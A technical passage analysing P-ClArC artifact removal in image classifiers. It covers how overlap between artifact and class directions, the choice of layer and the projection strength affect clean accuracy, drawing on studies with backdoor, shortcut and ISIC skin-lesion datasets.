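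The cosine of −0.62 between v and the head's weights also shows that the classifier uses v, but it can't show whether that use helps. Deleting v lowers accuracy by 2.2 points here because the head was using v to cancel noise. In an earlier example with similar cosines, deleting v raised accuracy because it removed noise from the score.

Holstege and colleagues also find that orthogonality before whitening can be misleading. Their method SPLICE, which deletes an artifact while preserving the class covariance, is equivalent to the simpler LEACE only when the artifact and class directions are orthogonal after whitening. They whiten with the covariance of all the data, which includes the difference between the classes. In the counterexample, this gives a cosine of −0.36, whereas whitening with the within-class covariance gives −0.8. When two classes share the same Σ, both cosines are zero in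 the same cases, but only the within-class cosine gives the remaining separation directly.

A whitened cosine needs far more data than an ordinary one. A covariance matrix for 512 dimensions has 131,328 distinct entries, and it has no inverse if it is estimated from fewer images than dimensions. Even with somewhat more images, Σ⁻¹ magnifies errors in directions of low variance. For a rare skin condition, the whitened cosine may be too uncertain to use without regularisation.

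### Several artifacts

When a network has several artifacts, researchers sometimes summarise the overlaps among all its concepts in one number. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* defines the orthogonality of concept i, with CAV cᵢ, as

Oᵢ = 1 − (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ |cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)|

where n is the number of concepts and the sum runs over all the others. The average orthogonality is the mean of Oᵢ over all concepts. It is 1 if all CAVs are at right angles and 0 if all are parallel. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, the CAVs form groups that point in similar or opposite directions. Attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, have similar CAVs.

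*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a related score for language models, based on the squared inner products between feature directions. In its numerical example, less overlap between features brought the model's output closer to the correct output after an intervention on one feature.

An average over many concepts can hide the one overlap that matters for accuracy. The CelebA classifier predicts blond hair, which is one of the 40 attributes, so the pattern vector for blond hair is a difference of class means. The experiment added a timestamp and a white box, making 42 concepts, so the timestamp's score averages its cosines with the other 41. A cosine of 0.9 with blond hair would lower that score by only 0.02.

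Projecting out artifacts can remove class information even when the artifacts' CAVs are orthogonal to each other. For example, the vectors (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are orthogonal and span the plane of the first two coordinates, so projecting out both completely removes a class difference of (1, 0, 0).

Bareeva and colleagues extend P-ClArC to several artifacts by deleting everything in the span of their CAVs, meaning every direction that one can form by adding multiples of them. The relevant overlap is therefore the fraction of d that lies in this span. If the columns of the matrix V are the CAVs, that fraction is

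R = |V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀd| / |d|

and the remaining distance between the class means is |d|√(1 − R²). For two CAVs with cosines c₁ and c₂ to d and a cosine ρ between them,

R² = (c₁² + c₂² − 2ρc₁c₂) / (1 − ρ²)

R is at least as large as the largest individual cosine and can be much larger. In this three-dimensional example, the class difference is d = (1, 0, 0), and the first artifact's CAV is (1, 2, 2)/3, which has a cosine of 0.33 with d. Two of the cases include a second artifact, whose CAV is orthogonal to d in both.

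| Second CAV | Its cosine with d | R | Class separation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33 | 94% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.45 | 89% |
| (0, 1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In the last row, subtracting a multiple of the second CAV from the first leaves (1, 0, 0)/3, which points exactly along d, though neither cosine shows this.

The last row also shows a risk of projecting out nearly parallel CAVs, here with a cosine of 0.94. Two CAVs for almost the same artifact may differ mainly because of sampling error. Projecting out both removes the direction of that error as completely as it removes the artifact, along with any class information in that direction.

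By chance alone, R is about √(k/m) for k unrelated CAVs in m dimensions. For ten artifacts in 512 dimensions this is 0.14, about three times the level for a single artifact. To account for correlated noise, one can whiten V and d before computing R.

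## How much accuracy was lost where overlap was measured?

Bareeva and colleagues trained nine image classifiers, measured in some of them how far the artifact directions overlap with the class directions, and corrected all nine with P-ClArC. Clean accuracy fell by between 7.8 and 89.7 percentage points. The reported F1 scores indicate that five of the corrected networks each assign every clean image to a single class, which isn't apparent from accuracy alone. Large overlaps and large losses occurred together, but the study gives cosines for only two of the nine networks, so how well overlap predicts accuracy loss remains open.

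### Datasets, networks and artifact-free examples

Two of the three datasets contain computer-generated birds. The software, FunnyBirds, assembles each bird from five parts, such as a beak and eyes, and places it in a scene with background objects. The backdoor dataset has two classes of 5,000 birds and one artifact, the green box from the earlier example, which is a shortcut for class 1.

The shortcut dataset has ten classes of 1,000 birds and ten artifacts, which are background objects in fixed positions relative to the bird. They appear only in class 0, where half the images contain between one and ten of them. Every scene has at least ten background objects in total, so a network can't recognise class 0 by the number of objects. Classes 0 to 3 differ only in their beaks, which makes the artifacts an attractive shortcut for recognising class 0.

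The third dataset, ISIC2019, has three naturally occurring artifacts. Band-aids correlate with NV (common moles), light reflections with BKL (benign keratosis-like lesions), and skin markers with both classes.

On each dataset, Bareeva and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a VGG16 and the smaller, more recent EfficientNet-B0. They applied P-ClArC after the last convolutional layer, using pattern vectors computed from matched images with and without the artifact. They removed all ten artifacts together in the shortcut dataset and all three together in ISIC.

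In the shortcut dataset, as in the backdoor dataset, all the artifact-free examples came from class 0, so the reference point was the mean of a single class. For ISIC2019, they came from whichever classes the artifact correlates with. When P-ClArC removes several artifacts, its reference point is the mean of the images that serve as artifact-free examples for all of them. The artifact-free examples for band-aids came only from NV and those for reflections only from BKL, so no image would qualify, and Bareeva and colleagues don't explain which images they averaged instead.

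### The overlap they found

The histograms described earlier, which show where clean images lie along an artifact's CAV, cover two of the ResNet18 networks. In the backdoor network, clean class-1 birds lie well towards the green box's side, and in the ISIC network, clean images vary along the CAV for reflections. Bareeva and colleagues also plotted the cosines between the ISIC network's class means and its three artifacts' CAVs, which show that the CAVs are not orthogonal to the classes.

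The most detailed measurement is for the EfficientNet-B0 trained on the shortcut dataset. It consists of 100 cosines, one between each artifact's CAV and each class mean. The table below summarises them. The last column was calculated for this reference and ignores the cosines' signs.

| Artifact | Cosine with class 0 | Largest cosine | Class with the largest cosine | Average size over all classes |
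|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | −0.75 | 7 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.78 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 8 | 0.24 |
| 5 | −0.23 | −0.74 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 7 | −0.27 | 0.33 | 8 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 9 | −0.36 | −0.73 | 7 | 0.41 |

The average absolute value of all 100 cosines is 0.40. EfficientNet-B0's last convolutional layer has 1,280 channels, so if each channel counts as one dimension, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. Chance overlap is higher in trained networks, as explained earlier, but values of 0.7 to 0.9 are hard to attribute to chance.

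Some of these CAVs contain information about the birds' beaks. Artifact 8 has cosines of 0.70, −0.27, 0.90 and −0.44 with classes 0, 1, 2 and 3. The birds in these classes differ only in their beaks, so a different beak is enough to move the class mean from one side of the CAV to the other. Deleting this direction removes some of the evidence that distinguishes the beaks. The CAV may contain this evidence because the object hides part of the beak in some images, as the green box did, but the cosines can't confirm this.

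Some of the ten CAVs may also be almost parallel to one another. The cosines for artifacts 1 and 6 differ by at most 0.11 in any class, and those for artifacts 3 and 8 have opposite signs in nine of the ten classes. Projecting out all ten may therefore carry the risk described earlier for almost parallel vectors.

Based on the largest single cosine for each class, the projection leaves at most 44% of the length of class 2's mean and at most 90% of class 1's. The true figures could be much lower. The differences among ten class means span at most nine dimensions, so ten CAVs could remove all of them. Calculating how much they remove would require the cosines between the CAVs, which the study doesn't report.

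### Clean accuracy before and after P-ClArC

All figures in the next table are percentages. The F1 score in the sixth column is the average of the scores for each class. An explanation of the last column follows the table.

| Dataset | Network | Before | After | Points lost | F1 after | F1 if the network predicted only one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 58.7 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
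| Backdoor | VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 38.9 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Backdoor | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 7.8 | 90.9 | 47.8 |
| Shortcut | ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 89.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shortcut | VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 87.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Shortcut | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| ISIC2019 | ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 22.3 | 21.5 | 9.5 |
| ISIC2019 | VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 15.7 | 30.9 | 9.7 |
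| ISIC2019 | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 33.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These losses are far larger than the 0.4 points that Dreyer and colleagues found on ImageNet after removing a timestamp. The studies differ in datasets, artifacts and number of directions removed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

Despite the loss of accuracy, P-ClArC left most of the networks' reliance on the artifact in place. Bareeva and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a prediction's score over the pixels of the image, to measure how much of the score comes from the artifact. P-ClArC lowered this share in all nine networks, but between 52% and 90% of it remained. The largest relative reduction was in the backdoor VGG16, where the share fell from 22.7% to 11.8%. In the ISIC ResNet18, it fell only from 9.1% to 8.2%, while clean accuracy dropped by 22.3 points.

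In a separate test with a reflection added to every ISIC test image, P-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8% but lowered ResNet18's from 50.1% to 45.1% and EfficientNet-B0's from 57.9% to 51.7%. Removing the artifact therefore didn't reliably improve accuracy, even when every image contained it.

### Networks that predict a single class

The last column of the table is this reference's own arithmetic. The F1 score of a class is twice the number of its images that the network gets right, divided by the sum of two counts: the images that belong to the class and the images that the network assigns to it. Suppose a network assigns every image to one class, and a fraction p of the images belong to that class. The accuracy is then p. The favoured class has an F1 score of 2p / (1 + p), every other class scores zero, and the average over K classes is

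F1 = 2p / (K(1 + p))

The formula matches the reported scores of the shortcut ResNet18, the shortcut EfficientNet-B0 and the ISIC EfficientNet-B0, as it was already known to do for the backdoor ResNet18 and VGG16. A match doesn't always prove that the network predicts one class. The backdoor ResNet18 would have the same accuracy and F1 score if it misclassified every clean class-0 bird and a third of the class-1 birds. But the corrected network recognises every class-0 bird that has a box, and Bareeva and colleagues observed errors in the opposite direction, from class 1 to class 0, so only a single predicted class fits all of these results.

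The other figures on the backdoor dataset are consistent with this account. The study also tested a conditional version of P-ClArC, which corrects an image only if the network assigns it to class 1. ResNet18's clean accuracy stayed at 40.1%, as expected if the projection moves every image to class 0, because the correction still applies to the class-1 birds that the network classifies correctly. With VGG16, the conditional version had no effect on accuracy for images with or without the box. That fits a projection that moves every image to class 1, since the images it corrects are already assigned to that class.

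The VGG16 trained on the shortcut dataset comes close to the same failure. The percentages suggest a test set of 934 clean images, 34 of them from class 0, and the corrected network classified 43 of the 934 correctly. If those 43 were all 34 images from class 0 and nine from one other class, the F1 score would be 2.4%, as reported. The network would then be predicting class 0 for almost all the other images.

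If a network predicts only one class, its accuracy is that class's share of the test set. This accounts for the whole difference in accuracy between the backdoor ResNet18 and VGG16. The shortcut EfficientNet-B0 scores higher than the ResNet18 only because its favoured class has 100 clean test images, while the ResNet18's has 34. These differences between networks don't measure how much class information each projection destroyed.

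The same effect makes the ISIC losses look mild. About half the images in ISIC2019 are common moles, so a network that always predicts this class would reach 51.5% accuracy, the same as the corrected EfficientNet-B0. ResNet18 lost 70% of its advantage over that baseline, and VGG16 lost 56%. A tool that labels every lesion as a harmless mole would be useless for detecting cancer, despite its 51.5% accuracy. Averaging accuracy over the classes, or reporting it separately for each class, would show this.

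### Shifted boundary or deleted information

Either deleted information or a shifted boundary could make a network predict a single class. The earlier two-class model gives a rough estimate of how much information could survive. Suppose the network starts at 98.8% accuracy, the reference point is the class-0 mean, and the head's weights point along the class difference. At a cosine of 0.87, the projection moves 99% of class-1 images to the class-0 side of the frozen head's boundary, but the classes remain partly separate, so a refitted head would reach about 87% accuracy. At a cosine of 0.95, the frozen head does just as badly, and a refitted one would reach only about 76%.

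In this model, most of the loss at a cosine of 0.87 comes from the shift. We can't tell whether the same is true of the backdoor ResNet18, because Bareeva and colleagues didn't publish its cosine. But part of the explanation is supported by their histogram, which shows clean class-1 birds far from the class-0 position that the projection assigns to every image.

The backdoor EfficientNet-B0 has an accuracy of 91.6%, which corresponds to 14 errors in 167 clean images. Its F1 score of 90.9% fits only if all 14 are class-0 birds that the network assigns to class 1, but the linear formula predicts errors mainly among class-1 birds. The formula also predicts the wrong class for VGG16's errors, so ResNet18 is the only one of the three backdoor networks that behaves as predicted.

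In the shortcut dataset, the predictions of ResNet18 and probably VGG16 shifted towards class 0, where the reference point lies. EfficientNet-B0's predictions must have shifted towards a different class, because after the correction it misclassified every class-0 bird that had an artifact. A linear head that classified the average clean class-0 bird correctly before the projection would still do so afterwards, because the projection doesn't move that point. The effect must therefore involve something the linear formula omits, perhaps a nonlinear step after the projected layer.

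Judging by the cosines, deleted information seems to matter more in the shortcut dataset than in the backdoor dataset. The projection removes up to ten directions, and some of them clearly distinguish the beaks. Refitting the head would show whether the shift or the deletion caused most of the damage. For EfficientNet-B0, a clean accuracy near the original 86.6% after refitting would mean that the shift caused almost all of it, and one near 10% would mean that deletion did.

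### Whether the overlap predicted the loss

Bareeva and colleagues state that the strong relationship between artifact and class directions "explains the strong negative impact" of the correction. They offered this explanation after the fact and didn't use the cosines to forecast a loss. They also didn't compare the size of the overlap with the size of the loss across artifacts, layers or networks.

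The study's data don't support a comparison between overlap and accuracy loss. All 100 cosines in the table come from the shortcut network, and the researchers removed its ten artifacts together, so all 100 correspond to one loss of 75.9 points. If overlap predicts damage, removing only artifact 8, whose cosines average 0.59 in absolute value, should reduce accuracy more than removing only artifact 7, whose cosines average 0.16. The study reports neither result. The only other network with measured cosines is the ISIC ResNet18, which lost 22.3 points. Two networks trained on different datasets can't establish a trend, and the shortcut network's accuracy could hardly have fallen further.

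One plot comes closer to relating how much is removed to how much accuracy is lost. It shows the clean accuracy of the VGG16 trained on the shortcut dataset against the number of artifacts removed, and accuracy is 4.6% when all ten are removed. The number of artifacts is a poor substitute for overlap because each new CAV may add a little overlap or a lot. Plotting the same accuracies against the fraction of each class difference that lies in the span of the removed CAVs would test whether overlap predicts accuracy loss.

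The cosines also conflict with a simple version of the overlap explanation, in which an artifact's direction overlaps mainly with the class it is a shortcut for, here class 0. Class 0 doesn't have the largest cosine for any of the ten artifacts. It ranks sixth of the ten classes by average size, and half of its cosines are negative, meaning that adding the artifact moves an activation away from the mean of clean class-0 birds.

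This is consistent with overlap causing damage, because accuracy can fall whenever any two classes differ along the deleted direction, even if neither contained the artifact in training. But it also means that checking only the affected class would underestimate the risk. For artifact 4, the cosine is 0.13 with class 0 but 0.62 with class 8.

Given the negative cosines, it is also unclear whether the network used all ten objects as evidence for class 0. Class means can't show this because they come from clean images. The gradients of the class-0 score could, since they measure whether moving an activation along each CAV raises that score.

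### Later experiments

The timestamp experiment in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* comes closer to testing whether overlap causes the loss, because it changes the CAV while keeping the network and the artifact the same. The timestamp appeared in 40% of the "blonde" portraits in CelebA and 0.5% of the others, which made it a shortcut for blond hair. P-ClArC with the ordinary CAV slightly improved accuracy on test images with an added timestamp, but significantly lowered it on clean ones. Accuracy on clean images fell less when P-ClArC used a CAV made orthogonal to other concepts.

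This supports the claim that reducing overlap reduces the accuracy loss. The comparison involves only two vectors, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost at a given cosine. The new CAV also suppressed the timestamp better, so it may have been a better estimate of the artifact's direction, and some of the benefit could come from that rather than from the lower overlap.

Delzer and Bender report much better results for P-ClArC in their reproducibility study. They tested it with ResNet-18 networks on five image collections, four of them in two versions, which gave nine cases. The tasks included recognising blond hair, detecting breast cancer in tissue samples and judging the maturity of ovarian follicles. When they supplied the correct artifact labels, P-ClArC improved the average group accuracy in all nine cases. This measure is the mean of the accuracies on four groups of test images,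 divided by class and by presence of the artifact.

Gains in average group accuracy varied widely. The largest, from 51.1% to 78.6%, was in a synthetic task where the network judges the brightness of a small square and the artifact is the background brightness. In one of the blond-hair tasks, where the artifact was the person's gender, average group accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 74.4%.

These improvements are compatible with the losses in the earlier study, because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the head after inserting the projection, whereas Bareeva and colleagues left it frozen. Fine-tuning can repair a shifted boundary, so good results would be expected if the shift causes much of the damage to frozen networks. But Delzer and Bender also searched for the best layer and type of CAV for each dataset, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the improvement.

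Average group accuracy can also rise while clean accuracy falls. If the correction raised accuracy by 20 points in both groups with the artifact and lowered it by 5 points in both groups without it, the average would rise by 7.5 points. In the brightness task, the researchers found that P-ClArC corrected many errors in the rare groups without reducing accuracy in the common ones. They don't report clean accuracy separately, and their P-ClArC results don't include cosines between the CAVs and the class directions. The study therefore shows that P-ClArC can be useful when the head adapts, but it doesn't test whether overlap predicts accuracy loss.

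Both studies used only convolutional networks. Vision transformers and large pretrained models may arrange artifacts and classes differently in their activations, so the losses reported here may not apply to them.

### What a proper test would record

The networks that Bareeva and colleagues trained would already allow a much stronger test. There are three networks for each dataset, and the backdoor dataset has one artifact, the shortcut dataset ten and ISIC2019 three, which makes 42 combinations of artifact and network. Projecting out one artifact at a time would give 42 accuracy losses to compare with 42 sets of overlaps, even without testing other layers. These results would not be fully independent, since each shortcut network would supply ten of them.

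For each combination, a test of the prediction would need to record:

- the overlap between the CAV and the differences between class means, measured on images that don't also serve to test accuracy, and the spread of clean images along the CAV;
- clean accuracy for each class before and after the projection, so that a network predicting one class is easy to recognise;
- the same accuracies with a reference point balanced across the classes, and with a refitted head, to separate the shift from the deleted information;
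- the loss from deleting a control direction, such as the difference between two random groups of clean images, since deleting any direction with high variance might lower accuracy.

Researchers should then fit the relationship between overlap and loss on some networks and test it on others. Even a cosine that only ranks the artifacts correctly by accuracy loss within one network would help in choosing which to project out. Estimating the loss in percentage points is harder, because the loss also depends on the separation of the classes, the reference point and the head.

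## At which layer does projection do the least damage?

No single layer is best for every artifact. In experiments, simple artifacts, such as a border that always covers the same pixels, seem to be best removed in early or middle layers, and complex ones, such as band-aids, in later layers. Most of this evidence is about how well the artifact is suppressed, and there is much less on clean accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues corrected all nine of their networks after the last convolutional layer, so their results can't show whether correcting an earlier layer would have done less damage.

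### What changes with depth

The early layers of an image network respond mainly to colours and edges, and the later ones to objects. Pahde and colleagues therefore expect the best layer to depend on the artifact. A colour change should have a clear direction early in the network, while a band-aid should have one only closer to the output.

The separation between classes also changes with depth. A mole and a melanoma share many colours and edges, so their mean activations may differ little in an early layer. Near the output, a linear head has to separate the classes, so training pushes their means apart along the directions the head uses. As explained earlier, the direction of an artifact that the network uses as evidence for a class must overlap with the head's weights. In a late layer, that direction will therefore tend to lie near the difference between the class means, which would make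 projecting it out more harmful there. This argument is based on how networks are trained, and there are no measurements to confirm it.

Early layers have a different weakness, which is that the artifact may not have a direction there yet. Suppose images with the artifact have the activation (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and images without it have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference between the means is zero and there is nothing to project out. But the next layer can compute

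ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 2 for every image with the artifact and 0 for every other image. The artifact now has a direction, one layer too late for the projection.

Later layers can also amplify whatever an early projection leaves behind. If the estimated CAV is 10° away from the artifact's true direction, 17% of the artifact's effect on the activation remains. A later layer that multiplies this remainder by six restores the effect to about its original size. A late projection has fewer layers after it that could do this.

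### One number per channel or one per position

A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each channel. There are two common ways to turn these grids into a vector, and the choice between them changes what projection removes.

A position-wise vector has a separate entry for every channel at every position. For the 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels mentioned earlier, the projection deletes one direction out of 25,088. A position-wise vector suits an artifact that always appears in the same place. But if the CAV comes from images with a timestamp in the bottom left corner, projecting it out may have little effect on a timestamp in the top right.

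A channel-wise vector has only 512 entries and is usually computed after averaging each channel over the grid or taking its maximum. The projection acts at all 49 positions, so it deletes 49 of 25,088 directions. It can suppress a timestamp anywhere in the image, but it also affects similar features, such as the digits of a digital clock, wherever they appear.

A channel-wise projection deletes a share of the activation that depends on the number of channels, which grows with depth in VGG16. The table lists this share and the cosine expected by chance, which is 1/√m for m channels.

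| Layer of VGG16 | Channels | Share of dimensions deleted | Typical cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 1 in 3 | 0.58 |
| First convolutional layer | 64 | 1 in 64 | 0.13 |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 256 | 1 in 256 | 0.06 |
| Last convolutional layer | 512 | 1 in 512 | 0.04 |

In an early layer, a channel-wise vector is therefore more likely to overlap with a class direction by chance. This reduces any advantage early layers might have from being less organised by class.

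In networks such as ResNet18, which average each channel over the spatial grid before a linear head, a channel-wise projection of the final feature map has the same effect as projecting the averaged vector, because averaging and projection are both linear.

### Colored MNIST

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC at the input and the first convolutional layer of a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits from MNIST. They had tinted 20% of the digits in each class with a colour specific to that class and left the rest white. They removed one colour at a time and measured accuracy on test sets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the digits had that colour. Accuracy on the 0% set is the clean accuracy, and accuracy on the 100% set shows how well the method suppresses the colour's effect.

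As the share of coloured digits rose, the corrected network outperformed the original, but its accuracy varied considerably between colours. Anders and colleagues suggest this is because they computed each CAV from a single class, so a vector for "blue" learned from zeros may not work as well on other digits. They chart the accuracies but give no exact figures in their discussion.

As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors in place of the CAVs. This severely reduced accuracy in every case, including at both layers on white digits. They conclude that the real CAVs represent the colours.

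The damage is surprisingly large. A colour image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2,352 numbers, so a random direction of length 1 accounts on average for only 1/2,352 of the squared distance between an image and the reference point, and deleting it should hardly affect a prediction. The damage could be this large because the vectors were channel-wise, with one number per channel. At the input, a random direction would then typically have a cosine of 0.58 with white, and deleting it would fade and tint the digits. Or the random vectors may have been longer than 1, in which case the formula would subtract far more than the component along them. In either case, the control is a poor guide to the damage from deleting an arbitrary direction in a deep layer.

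In a second test, Anders and colleagues added the CAV to the activations instead of colouring the digits. Even for this simple artifact, the best layer depended on the criterion. P-ClArC improved accuracy more at the first convolutional layer than at the input, but their heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that influence an output, indicated that the CAV captured the colour more precisely at the input.

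### Three depths in VGG16

Anders and colleagues also applied P-ClArC to VGG16 networks at the input (layer 0) and at layers 4 and 10. They used heatmaps to compare layers 4 and 10 on six ImageNet artifacts. Layer 4 worked better for a laptop lid, a border and rounded image corners, which occupy the same pixels in each affected image. Layer 10 worked better for mannequin heads, coloured patterns and bare upper bodies, which vary in appearance and position.

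The same labelled examples can lead P-ClArC to remove different features at different layers, as happened with the rounded-corner artifact. All the images with rounded corners showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, a kind of shawl, and "stole" was the correct class. At layer 4, P-ClArC reduced the influence of the corners, but at layer 10 it mainly reduced the influence of the stole and even increased that of the corners.

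For the ISIC2019 skin photographs, the researchers added the band-aid's CAV to every activation and then applied P-ClArC. The table shows the mean probability that the network gave to each image's true class and to NV (common moles), the class associated with band-aids.

| Layer | Class | Unmodified images | CAV added | CAV added, then P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
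| 0 | NV | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | True class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | NV | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 10 | NV | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At layer 0, adding the CAV lowered the probability of NV to zero, although a band-aid should raise it. The vector therefore didn't represent the band-aid as the network used it. At layers 4 and 10 the probability rose as expected. The heatmaps were more precise at layer 10, where P-ClArC reduced the influence of the band-aids and increased that of the moles. At layer 4, it often reduced the influence of the moles too.

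The last column is more useful as a rough measure of side effects than of suppression, because P-ClArC removes any added multiple of v, whatever v represents. If the test only adds v, the corrected network gives the same output as it would for the unmodified image. The true class's probability is 0.14 below its original value at layer 0 but only 0.01 below at layers 4 and 10.

These differences do not measure clean accuracy. Anders and colleagues describe mixing the CAV and the original activation in equal parts, so some of the shortfall may come from halving the activation. They also used the training images, on which the network was very confident, while its accuracy on held-out images was 82.15%. A projection that barely affects confident predictions could still flip many uncertain ones.

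A network that predicted gender from photographs of faces gave a less favourable result at layer 10. The artifact was a shirt collar, which is more common among men in the Adience dataset. After the same procedure, the mean probability of "male" was 0.40, compared with 0.51 for unmodified images. At layer 0, the mean probability was within 0.04 of its original value, but the CAV there didn't represent collars properly.

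Anders and colleagues give two possible reasons for the shift at layer 10. The network may have relied heavily on collars, or the CAV may also have contained other features associated with men. The heatmaps support the second explanation, since P-ClArC also reduced the influence of uncovered ears. On the unmodified test images, the correction fixed a larger percentage of the wrong predictions than it broke of the right ones, but overall accuracy still fell because 94.02% of the predictions were already right.

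### Alignment and fine-tuning across 13 layers

Pahde and colleagues examined all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, using pairs of images with and without an artifact. They measured alignment and separability at these layers. Alignment is the average cosine between the CAV and the change in activation for each pair. Separability is how well the position along the CAV distinguishes images with the artifact from images without it. Pattern vectors had better alignment at every layer, while filter vectors had better separability.

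Alignment is the more relevant measure for a projection because it shows whether one direction can represent the artifact. Suppose the artifact moves half the images along (1, 0) and the other half along (0, 1). The best single direction is (1, 1)/√2, which has an alignment of 0.71, and projecting it out leaves each change at 71% of its original length. A direction with good alignment can still overlap with a class direction.

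Pahde and colleagues also corrected VGG16 at each layer, but they fine-tuned it with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV instead of projecting. They plotted its accuracy on images with the artifact, which measures how well the correction suppresses the artifact's effect. Pattern vectors did better than filter vectors in the layers near the output. The researchers report clean accuracy at only one selected layer per network and artifact. The table shows some of these results for pattern vectors, in percent.

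| Network and layer | Artifact | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy with artifact, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 11th convolutional | Brightness in hand X-rays | 78, 78 | 50, 75 |
| VGG16, 11th convolutional | Timestamp in skin images | 82, 80 | 28, 69 |
| VGG16, 12th convolutional | Band-aid in skin images | 83, 82 | 75, 79 |
| ResNet18, last convolutional | Timestamp in skin images | 84, 76 | 54, 73 |
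| Vision transformer, last fully connected | Timestamp in skin images | 88, 88 | 67, 73 |

The brightness result shows that a simple artifact doesn't always need an early correction, at least when the network can adapt. The ResNet18 result shows that a late correction can reduce clean accuracy by eight points even with fine-tuning. Because the rows differ in network and artifact as well as layer, they can't show that the layer caused the difference.

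Anders and colleagues compared layers more directly using another fine-tuning method. It adds the artifact's CAV to the activations of randomly selected training images from all classes, so the artifact no longer indicates one class. Clean accuracy matched an ordinary fine-tuned network's at all three layers they tested. Only suppression of the artifact depended on the layer, and it was best at the input for a jigsaw pattern and at layer 10 for mannequin heads. A frozen head can't adapt as a fine-tuned one can, so clean accuracy could depend much more on the layer when P-ClArC is used alone.

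### Choosing a layer

Nobody appears to have published both the overlap between artifact and class directions and the clean accuracy after projection for every layer of one network. Without those results, we can only guess that overlap grows with depth, or that projecting at the layer with the smallest overlap reduces accuracy the least.

The evidence does support testing several layers directly:

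1. Compute a pattern vector at each candidate layer from pairs of images with and without the artifact, and discard layers where alignment is poor.
2. Add the vector to the activations and check that the score of the associated class rises. This would have ruled out the input layer for band-aids.
3. Apply P-ClArC at each remaining layer, with a reference point balanced across the classes. Measure accuracy on validation images with the artifact and, separately for each class, on clean ones.
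4. Choose the layer with the best accuracy on images with the artifact among those where the clean loss is acceptable, and confirm the result on new images.

For VGG16, this takes at most 13 passes through the validation images per artifact and no training. A result from one layer may not hold at the next, since Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers.

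If there is time to test only a few layers, a middle layer is a reasonable start for an artifact with a fixed position and appearance, and a late layer for an object that varies. There is less evidence on vision transformers, because Pahde and colleagues corrected them only at the last layer.

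## How much accuracy does a weaker projection save?

P-ClArC removes an activation's whole displacement along the artifact's CAV, but a weaker projection removes only part of it. In the two-class model used earlier, removing half reduces clean accuracy by less than a tenth as much as removing all of it. However, half of the artifact's influence remains, so a strong artifact can still decide the prediction. Nobody appears to have published a test of this tradeoff for P-ClArC, so the evidence from trained networks comes mainly from related methods.

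### Partial projection

A partial projection has a strength g between 0 and 1:

a' = a − g · v vᵀ(a − z)

At g = 0 the activation stays as it was, and g = 1 gives ordinary P-ClArC.

Suppose the head is linear with weight vector w, and an artifact moves an activation k units along v. A partial projection of strength g reduces the artifact's effect on the score from k · wᵀv to (1 − g) · k · wᵀv. If the CAV v differs slightly from the artifact's true direction, the part of the artifact that does not lie along v remains at every strength.

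A weaker projection changes each clean image's score by exactly g times as much as full projection does. Clean accuracy doesn't fall in the same proportion, because a prediction flips only when its score crosses the threshold.

### The strength curve

The following numbers are this reference's own calculation. They continue the example with class means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), independent noise of standard deviation 1 and a head with w = (1, 0), where c is the cosine between v and w. With z = (0, 0), the mean score of the positive class is 2(1 − gc²) and the standard deviation is √(1 − g(2 − g)c²), so the accuracy is

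Φ(2(1 − gc²) / √(1 − g(2 − g)c²))

The table shows the results for c = 0.8. The last two columns use the mean of the negative class as the reference point.

| Strength g | Artifact's push left | Rotation of the boundary | Accuracy, z midway | Accuracy, z at the negative mean | Positive class only, z at the negative mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 8° | 97.6% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
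| 0.5 | 50% | 19° | 97.0% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 35° | 95.0% | 77.5% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 53° | 88.5% | 58.7% | 17.5% |

With z midway, the first half of the suppression lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and the last quarter lowers it by 6.5. The curve starts with a slope of zero because the original boundary is the best one for artifact-free images. Images of both classes are equally common along it, so a small rotation corrects about as many errors as it causes. For small g, the loss therefore grows with the square of g.

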